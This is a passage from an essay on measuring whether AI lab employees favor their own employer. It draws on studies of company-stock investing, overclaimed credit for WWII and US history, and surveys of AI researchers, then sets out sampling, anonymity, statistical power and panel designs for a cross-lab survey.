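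Benartzi found that employees mostly followed past returns. At the firms whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, they put 10.37% of these contributions into company stock, compared with 39.70% at the firms whose shares had done best. If they had been using private knowledge, how much they invested should have predicted how the shares did afterward, but it didn't. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) found a similar effect of past returns among 94,191 plan members. Any investor can make the mistake of expecting a successful run to continue, so it isn't necessarily favoritism.

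In *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (2009), the economist Lauren Cohen looked for loyalty by comparing employees of single-business companies with employees of conglomerates. Someone at a company that only makes tires can invest in just the business she works for, while someone in a conglomerate's tire division has to buy shares in the whole company, which may also sell insurance. If loyalty to the people they work with drives employees' choices, company stock should appeal less to those at conglomerates. Employees of single-business companies put 10 percentage points (75%) more of their contributions into company stock, which implies about 23%, compared with 13% for conglomerate employees.

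Familiarity would produce the same difference even if neither employee thought well of the employer. The tire maker's employee may buy its shares because she understands tires, while the conglomerate's employee may hesitate to buy because he knows nothing about insurance.

Employees might also have a rational reason to hold the shares. *Inside information and own company stock puzzle* points out that anything employees learn about their future earnings is also information about the company's stock, because both depend on how the company does. What they learn makes the shares less risky for them than for other investors. Employees of a conglomerate would learn less about the stock from news about their own division. The theory can therefore explain why people hold so much company stock without assuming that they overrate their employer.

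Plan rules also affect how much employees invest in company stock. NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003) reports that employees put less into company stock when a plan offers more choices, and the data are consistent with people splitting their money evenly among the options. Someone who does this puts 25% into company stock if there are four options and 10% if there are ten, whatever she thinks of her employer.

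Shareholdings would be an even weaker test at AI labs. A company's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, so an engineer who thinks her lab is reckless might keep its shares because she expects the recklessness to increase profits. Labs also give employees equity as part of their pay, so owning it may not reflect a choice. Google DeepMind's staff, like the conglomerate employees in Cohen's study, can't buy shares in their own lab alone.

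A small experiment could separate loyalty from belief. A researcher gives a lab employee $100 to divide between two contracts, one that pays if her lab keeps a promise and another that pays the same amount if a rival keeps a similar one. Suppose she gives both promises a 60% chance but puts $80 on her own lab. Her forecasts don't justify the extra $30 above an even split, so it looks like loyalty. If she instead forecasts 80% for her lab and 40% for the rival, the forecasts themselves may contain favoritism, and the researcher can check them against what happens.

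### Credit that adds up to more than 100%

When several groups contribute to one achievement, their true shares of the credit can't add up to more than 100%. If the shares they claim add up to more, at least one group has claimed too much, and a researcher can know this without any outside score.

Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, surveyed 1,338 people from 11 countries. They asked people from eight Allied countries what percentage of the victory their own country was responsible for, and the average answers added up to 309%. They then had everyone divide 100% between the eight countries and "other countries". The shares that people gave their own country still added up to 191%. The results for four of the countries were:

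| | Own share, when asked only about own country | Own share, when all shares had to total 100% | Share given by people from the other 10 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |
| New Zealand | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The totals prove that people overclaimed, but they don't show which people did. The Russians seem to have overclaimed the most compared with the credit others gave them, but Roediger and colleagues consider the Russian view understandable. About 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, compared with 416,800 Americans in the entire war, and most historians regard that battle as the turning point. The other countries may have given the Soviet Union too little credit, just as a lab's rivals may all underrate it.

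People may also overclaim without trying to flatter their country. Most of the national groups got about 90% of the questions right in a basic quiz on the war, so they weren't ignorant of it. But they had learned far more about their own country's part, and examples that come to mind easily can seem more important than they were. Even the three defeated Axis countries claimed 140% of their side's effort. (The question asked about "the war effort", though, and people might have claimed less if it had asked who was to blame for the defeat.)

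Americans do the same with their home states. Putnam, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Narcissism*, asked 2,898 people how much their state had contributed to the country's history. The average answers ranged from 9% for Iowa to 41% for Virginia and added up to 907%. The question mentioned that there are 50 states and that the total should be 100%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State’s Role in Building the Nation*. Answering questions about American history first didn't lower the estimates.

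WashU's *Sorry Virginia, U.S. history isn't all about you* reports that outsiders gave Virginia 24%, which was lower than Virginians' own answer but still high. If Virginia's true share were 10%, Virginians would have overestimated it by 31 points and outsiders by 14. Only the 17-point difference could come from living there. Some of the excess in these studies therefore comes from people being bad at estimating small percentages.

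Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley made a further objection in 2016, that totals rise with the number of claimants. Suppose everybody overclaims by 5 points. Three claimants will reach a total of 115%, but 50 will reach 350%, although none of them is more biased than before. A fairer comparison subtracts 100 from the total and divides by the number of claimants:

| | Claimants | Total claimed | Average excess |
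|---|---|---|---|
| Axis countries | 3 | 140% | 13 points |
| Allied countries | 8 | 309% | 26 points |
| US states | 50 | 907% | 16 points |

The states' total is almost three times the Allies', but their average excess is smaller. The Allies' figure is also a minimum, because countries outside the survey deserve some of the credit. The average excesses aren't perfectly comparable either, because members of a larger group have more people to overlook.

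A survey of labs could ask each staff to divide 100% of the credit for an achievement, such as developing the methods now used to test models for dangerous abilities, among the five labs and everyone else. Leniency would no longer be a problem, because nobody can give all the labs a generous share. Suppose the five staffs claim 40%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 15% for their own labs. These claims add up to 130%, so the staffs overclaim by at least 6 points on average, and by more if universities did some of the work. The question would have to list the methods that count. Otherwise each staff could count mainly the methods its own lab works on, and every claim could be correct by that staff's definition.

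To distinguish favoritism from uneven memory, the survey should also ask about blame, such as how much each lab has contributed to the pressure to release models quickly. If staff only remember more of what happens at their own lab, they should claim too much credit and too much blame. If they claim more credit but accept less blame than outsiders assign them, memory alone is a poor explanation.

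### Where people choose to work

Job moves give evidence of people's preferences that doesn't depend on what they say. In 2018 the economist Isaac Sorkin ranked American employers by where workers chose to go. His method ranks a firm highly if it attracts people from other highly ranked firms and loses few of its own. If everyone at a lab calls it the best but many leave for the same competitor, the departures are a reason to doubt the praise.

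Raw counts of moves can mislead, however, because a growing company makes more job offers. Suppose A offers jobs to 80 of B's employees and 20 accept, while B offers jobs to 20 of A's employees and 10 accept. Twice as many people move to A as to B, even though only 25% accepted A's offers, compared with 50% for B's. To calculate these rates, a researcher would need to know how many offers were rejected, which companies rarely publish.

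Differences in pay cause a similar problem. If B's offers came with double the salary, its higher acceptance rate may not reflect which lab people admire. Researchers could compare only offers with similar pay, but shares in a private company are hard to value, and people also move for more computing power, a shorter commute or a favorite colleague. An engineer may join a lab she considers less careful because she hopes to improve it.

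Moves also can't separate favoritism from selection, which takes surveys of the same people before and after they change jobs.

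## What AI researchers and lab staff have been asked, and what a full survey would need

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which the staff of several AI labs rate every lab. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people who work on AI, but mostly about the technology. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, for example, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, as Fortune reported. Such an answer doesn't show which companies the respondent trusts. A few other surveys each provide a small part of the data a cross-rating survey would collect.

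### Trust in named companies in 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked AI researchers to rate named companies. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated five organizations chosen at random from a longer list. For each one, they rated how much they would trust it to act in the public's best interests if it were in a position to strongly shape advanced AI, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

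OpenAI averaged 1.50, Microsoft 1.43, DeepMind 1.37, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic and xAI didn't exist at the time, and OpenAI had announced only that March that it would stop being purely a nonprofit.

The most useful result for measuring favoritism concerns countries. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents who had taken their first degree in the United States with those who had taken it in China. Their regression implies these averages:

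| | Western companies | Chinese companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in the US | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Studied in China | 1.56 | 1.29 | 0.27 |

Researchers who had studied in China trusted both Western and Chinese companies more than US-educated researchers did, which looks like leniency. Both groups trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, by 0.71 points among the US-educated and 0.27 among the China-educated. Rankings alone would therefore have suggested that only the US-educated researchers favored their own side. The difference between the two gaps, 0.44 points, is the sum of the two groups' favoritism toward their own side. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. As in any study of only two groups, the 0.44 points could come entirely from either one.

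A first degree is also a weaker form of membership than a job. Very few respondents did research in China, and only 9 to 21 people who had studied there rated each Western or Chinese company.

Zhang and colleagues' tables of trust break the ratings down only by where in the world people studied and worked and by whether they were in academia or industry. Because the industry group combines Facebook's staff with Google's and Amazon's, the tables can't show whether any of them favored their employer. Industry researchers gave Facebook 0.74 and academics gave it 0.56. If five of the 29 industry researchers who rated Facebook worked there, and each rated it a point higher than the others did, they would account for nearly all of that gap. The gap could also be due to chance.

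### What people inside and outside labs want labs to do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 92 experts in the spring of 2023 and received 51 responses, 25 from lab staff, 13 from academics and 13 from people in civil society. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what labs should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 among civil society respondents and 1.16 among academics.

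The lab respondents seem to have expected slightly more of labs than outsiders did. This is some evidence against the explanation that insiders rate labs highly because they expect less of them, rather than out of favoritism. But the lab respondents showed less support for some measures that would constrain labs. Their average support for notifying a government before releasing a powerful model was 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. Their average for pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant.

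The overall difference was significant, but the test pooled all 2,285 ratings from the 51 people. Someone who strongly agrees with one precaution will probably agree with the next, so these ratings carry much less information than 2,285 independent ones would. The researchers also picked people with a record in safety and governance, who may not think like the average engineer at their lab. Respondents did not have to say whether any particular lab followed the practices.

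A much larger survey has the opposite problem, because few of its respondents are likely to work at the leading labs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and the other 23% included people in government as well as industry.

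Researchers at companies were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%). The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work (47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought so). If industry researchers are too relaxed about risk, cross-ratings can't reveal it, because the bias would be industry-wide.

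### Staff describing their own employer

Other surveys have asked people about their own workplaces. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) collected 796 complete responses from AI professionals in industry and academia between November 2023 and March 2024. Respondents could name their employer, and they rated statements about it such as "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others."

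Each person rated only their own employer, so if one company's staff gave higher marks, they could be happier, more lenient or more loyal. Abdulsalam and colleagues also worded every statement positively and listed the most favorable answer first, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would make their employer look good. For a study of bias, it would be better to word half the statements negatively.

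The survey closest to the right population comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI companies' employees. Its 2026 survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents answer questions about which concerns staff could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't appear to have released any results yet.

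AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that they therefore can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This is a sensible way to get honest answers, but a cross-rating survey can't make the same promise because its purpose is to compare labs. It could promise not to publish a ranking of labs, and to report own-lab effects under code letters. Even then, readers might guess which lab is which, and employees might not want their colleagues to look biased.

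Labs may also survey their own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, notes that xAI's framework is the only one to mention employee surveys. But xAI describes asking staff for their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability, rather than on how careful xAI is.

### Whom to ask

A full survey should represent each lab's whole staff, or at least the same kinds of people at every lab. But a simple random sample would contain very few of the best-informed employees. By Glass.ai's disputed count, about 3.4% of the staff at four labs work full-time on safety, so a random sample of 50 would include about two safety staff.

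A researcher could instead choose 25 safety staff and 25 other employees from each lab, then weight their answers by each group's share of the workforce. Suppose the safety staff rate their lab 5 and the others rate it 8. The plain average is 6.5, which represents neither group nor the workforce as a whole. If safety staff make up 3.4% of the workforce, the weighted average is 7.9. This is worth reporting as an estimate of staff opinion in general, and the 5 is also worth reporting because it reflects informed opinion. However, the weighted average depends almost entirely on the 25 employees outside safety, so it is only about as precise as the average from a random sample of 27.

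Samples should also match on how long people have worked at a lab. New hires at Google were more optimistic than longer-serving colleagues, so a lab that doubled in size last year might look more biased than a stable one only because its staff are newer.

The next difficulty is finding the employees. O'Donovan and colleagues had no list of AI researchers, so they invited people who had recently published papers. At a lab, this would miss most people in security, sales and policy. The labs have complete staff lists but may not help. xAI, for example, didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's latest questionnaire. Public profiles are a workable substitute, though security staff may be less likely to have them.

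An open invitation would be easier but would draw far more staff from some labs than from others. In July 2026, employees of several labs signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list of signatories from when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A survey with those proportions could measure favoritism at Anthropic fairly precisely, but the extra Anthropic respondents would do little to improve the estimate for Meta, which depends mostly on Meta's own staff.

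### People who don't answer

Most people invited to the two larger surveys did not respond. The response rate was 17% for Zhang and colleagues and 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues, compared with 55% for the much smaller survey of safety and governance experts.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Suppose half of a lab's staff rate it 8 and half rate it 5, for a true average of 6.5. If 30% of the admirers and 10% of the critics answer, the survey's average is 7.25. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same wrong average with a smaller margin of error. The average could also be too low, if critics are keener to respond. The error would matter most if it differed between labs, for instance because critics at one lab were more afraid to respond.

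Zhang and colleagues looked up a random sample of 446 people who hadn't responded and compared them with those who had. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80%, compared with 68%), and their papers had less influence by a common measure. A researcher could compare lab employees' roles, seniority and former employers in the same way. Because this wouldn't show what the employees who didn't respond think of their lab, the researcher could also choose some of them at random and offer a much larger payment for answering two or three questions. If their ratings are lower than those of the original respondents, the main results are probably too high.

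### Knowing where people work without knowing who they are

AIWI makes every question optional, including the one about a respondent's employer. That suits a survey about speaking up, but a cross-rating survey needs this answer. If someone rates Anthropic 8 and OpenAI 6, we need to know whether she works for either company and, if so, which one.

Leaving out everyone who doesn't name their employer could bias the results, because the people most afraid of being identified may also be the most critical. It would be better to require the employer's name, explain why it is necessary before people begin, and make almost everything else optional. Anyone unwilling to give the name can then decline the whole survey, and will at least count as a nonrespondent.

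The researcher also has to keep impostors out. Suppose 45 of 50 respondents give Lab A an 8, and the other five are a rival's employees who pose as Lab A staff and give it a 0. Lab A's average falls from 8 to 7.2. AIWI checks its respondents through how it recruits them and with trivia questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. It also looks for conflicting answers and odd patterns in how people move through the survey. These checks might catch a prankster but not a former employee, who would know the trivia.

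A stronger method uses two organizations. The first confirms where a person works and gives them a random one-time code that shows only their employer. The second runs the survey and sees the code and the answers, but not the person's name. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* describes a simpler version, in which people gave their names and affiliations in one questionnaire and their opinions in another.

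Privacy promises have to be exact, because lab employees are likely to read them closely. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The two statements may refer to different data, such as IP addresses in the first and completion times in the second, but the apparent contradiction might still lead a suspicious engineer to close the page.

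A legal duty to keep quiet still applies in an anonymous survey. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. US federal rules, a California law called SB 53 and the EU's AI Act protect people who report wrongdoing, but rating a lab's security 3 out of 10 may not count as a report. The survey should ask for ratings, not evidence, and leave out comment boxes, where respondents might reveal secrets or identify themselves by their wording. A lawyer should review the questions, especially if former employees will answer them.

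Published results can also make respondents identifiable. With four types of role and three bands of tenure, 50 respondents at a lab would fall into 12 groups of about four. Abdulsalam and colleagues didn't report on groups of fewer than 10 people within an employer, or fewer than 30 across employers. Under that rule, the researcher could probably publish each lab's results by tenure or by broad type of role, but not by both together.

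Readers can sometimes work out a small group's withheld results from the averages a survey does publish. Suppose a lab's 50 respondents rate its security 7.0 on average, and the 46 who aren't on the security team rate it 7.2. Anyone can calculate that the four security staff gave it an average of 4.7, and their manager may know who they are. Zhang and colleagues decided not to release individual answers because AI researchers are a small enough population that others might recognize respondents, and lab staff are an even smaller one. An independent analyst could instead check the results under a confidentiality agreement.

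### Enough people, but too few labs

The number of respondents needed depends on how much people at the same lab disagree. For three labs with *n* respondents each, the standard error of an own-lab effect, meaning its typical error from the luck of who answers, is

*standard error = √[2.5σ²(1 − ρ) / n]*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings that one lab's staff give to one lab, and ρ is the correlation between the ratings that one person gives to different labs. A high ρ helps because it reflects differences in how leniently people grade, which the formula for own-lab effects removes.

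The 2.5 is the sum of the squared weights in that formula. A's staff contribute their rating of A minus half their rating of each rival, and the squares of 1, ½ and ½ add up to 1.5. The staffs of B and C each contribute half the difference between their ratings of two labs, which adds 0.5 for each staff.

Suppose σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and 50 people answer at each lab. The standard error is then √0.1, or about 0.32. A survey has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is an own-lab effect of about 0.9 points. Detecting a half-point effect with the same probability would take about 157 people per lab.

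With a larger number of labs, L, the 2.5 becomes L/(L − 1) + 1/(L − 2). For five labs this is 1.58, so a survey of 50 people at each could detect an effect of about 0.7 points. Showing that one lab's staff is more biased than another's is harder and would take a difference of about 1.0 point between their own-lab effects.

These calculations assume that everyone rates every lab. Zhang and colleagues' method of giving each person a random selection works well for a long list of organizations, but with five labs it would lose information for little benefit.

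They also assume that the only source of error is who happens to answer. But one lab's staff may have a special liking or dislike for a particular rival, and surveying more of them wouldn't remove the distortion this causes. Suppose these likes and dislikes are unrelated to each other and have a standard deviation of half a point. The standard errors then become:

| | 50 staff per lab | 5,000 staff per lab |
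|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Five labs | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Surveying a hundred times as many people at the same labs would barely improve the estimates. Surveying 250 people at five labs would give more accurate estimates than surveying 15,000 people at three. So it might be worth adding Microsoft, which AIWI includes, or some of the smaller companies in the AI Safety Index, if enough employees at other labs know them well enough to rate them.

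Having few labs is an even bigger problem for explaining favoritism than for measuring it. A researcher might want to know whether staff at labs with poor outside scores favor their employer more. With only five labs, the correlation between outside score and favoritism would have to be at least 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant, however many employees answered. This requirement matters less to someone interested only in these five labs, because they are then the whole population rather than a sample.

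### Choosing the analysis before seeing the answers

A researcher running a survey like this could reach a preferred conclusion in many ways, such as by choosing among several outside ratings or deciding whether to count employees who joined last month. Zhang and colleagues preregistered their analysis, meaning they published a plan for it in advance. The analysis in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* was also preregistered, and the paper lists where it departed from the plan.

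The plan should cover even small decisions, such as how to treat "don't know" answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the overall average when they calculated their summary figures. In a cross-rating survey, doing this could distort own-lab effects in the same way as forcing people to guess.

A plan should also limit the number of tests. Five labs and six questions give 30 own-lab effects. If no staff were biased, one or two of the 30 would probably appear significant at the usual 5% level. The Holm method, which both surveys used, guards against this. It compares the p-value of the strongest result with 5% divided by 30, the next strongest with 5% divided by 29, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This correction makes small effects harder to detect. With 50 people at each of five labs, and ignoring special likes and dislikes, the smallest effect the survey could reliably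 detect would rise from 0.7 points to as much as 1.0. A researcher who cares mostly about one question, such as how carefully each lab handles risk, should name it in the plan as the main test.

### Before and after a change of job

A survey of current staff, however large, can't show whether they admired their lab before they joined. To find that out, researchers have to survey the same people more than once, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for studying how AI researchers' attitudes change.

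Suppose a researcher surveys people who have job offers from Lab A before they decide, and again a year later. Some join A, and others turn it down and stay at a university. They rate A as follows:

| | Before deciding | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined A | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Turned A down | 6.3 | 6.5 |

After a year, A's new employees rate it 1.8 points higher than the people who turned it down do. Selection accounts for 1.2 points of that difference, which existed before anybody started work. The ratings from people who turned A down then rose by 0.2 points, perhaps because everyone heard some good news about A. The new employees' ratings rose by 0.8 points, so the other 0.6 points of the difference appeared after they joined.

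Those 0.6 points could still reflect private knowledge rather than favoritism, so both groups should also rate A's published safety framework each time. If the new employees' rating of this public document rises just as much, favoritism becomes more likely.

People who turned A down to join a rival belong in a separate group. They may start to underrate A once they compete with it, which would make A's employees look more biased than they are.

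If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and a person's two ratings of A have a correlation of 0.7, reliably detecting the 0.6 points would take about 105 people in each group. Few outsiders could find that many people with offers from one lab, so it would be more practical to survey doctoral students before they apply anywhere. A third of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were doctoral students. Their survey also included people who had taken part in a similar one in 2016, so it is possible to find AI researchers again after several years. The survey should ask students whether they have interned at a lab, since some will have.

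People who move between labs provide an even better test. Suppose some employees move from A to B and others from B to A, and they all rate both labs a year before and a year after moving. The table shows their rating of A minus their rating of B:

| | A year before moving | A year after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from A to B | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Moved from B to A | −0.5 | +1.0 |

After moving, everyone in both groups has worked at both labs, so they have roughly the same private knowledge. They still disagree by 2 points, and each group prefers its current employer. Selection doesn't easily explain these preferences either, because each group preferred the lab it was about to leave a year before moving.

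The test can mislead because people's knowledge of their old lab goes out of date, and a quarrel with a manager could lower someone's opinion of a lab in her last few months there. Surveying people every three months would help show when their opinions changed. If an employee's rating of A fell before she applied to B, disillusionment probably caused the move. If it fell only after she started at B, her new membership better explains the drop.

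It is also important to keep surveying people who leave the industry altogether. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on them. Fewer may follow through, but a controversial decision could still lead many of a lab's critics to leave at once, which would raise its average rating among remaining staff. With the leavers' answers, the researcher can calculate the average for everyone who worked there before the decision.

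This requires linking each person's answers over several years, which makes it harder to keep them anonymous. Each person could use the same random code every time, so that the people analyzing the answers never learn their name. But only a handful of people may move from one given lab to another in a year, and their former colleagues will know who moved. The researcher should therefore combine moves between all the labs and publish only the average change toward the new employer.
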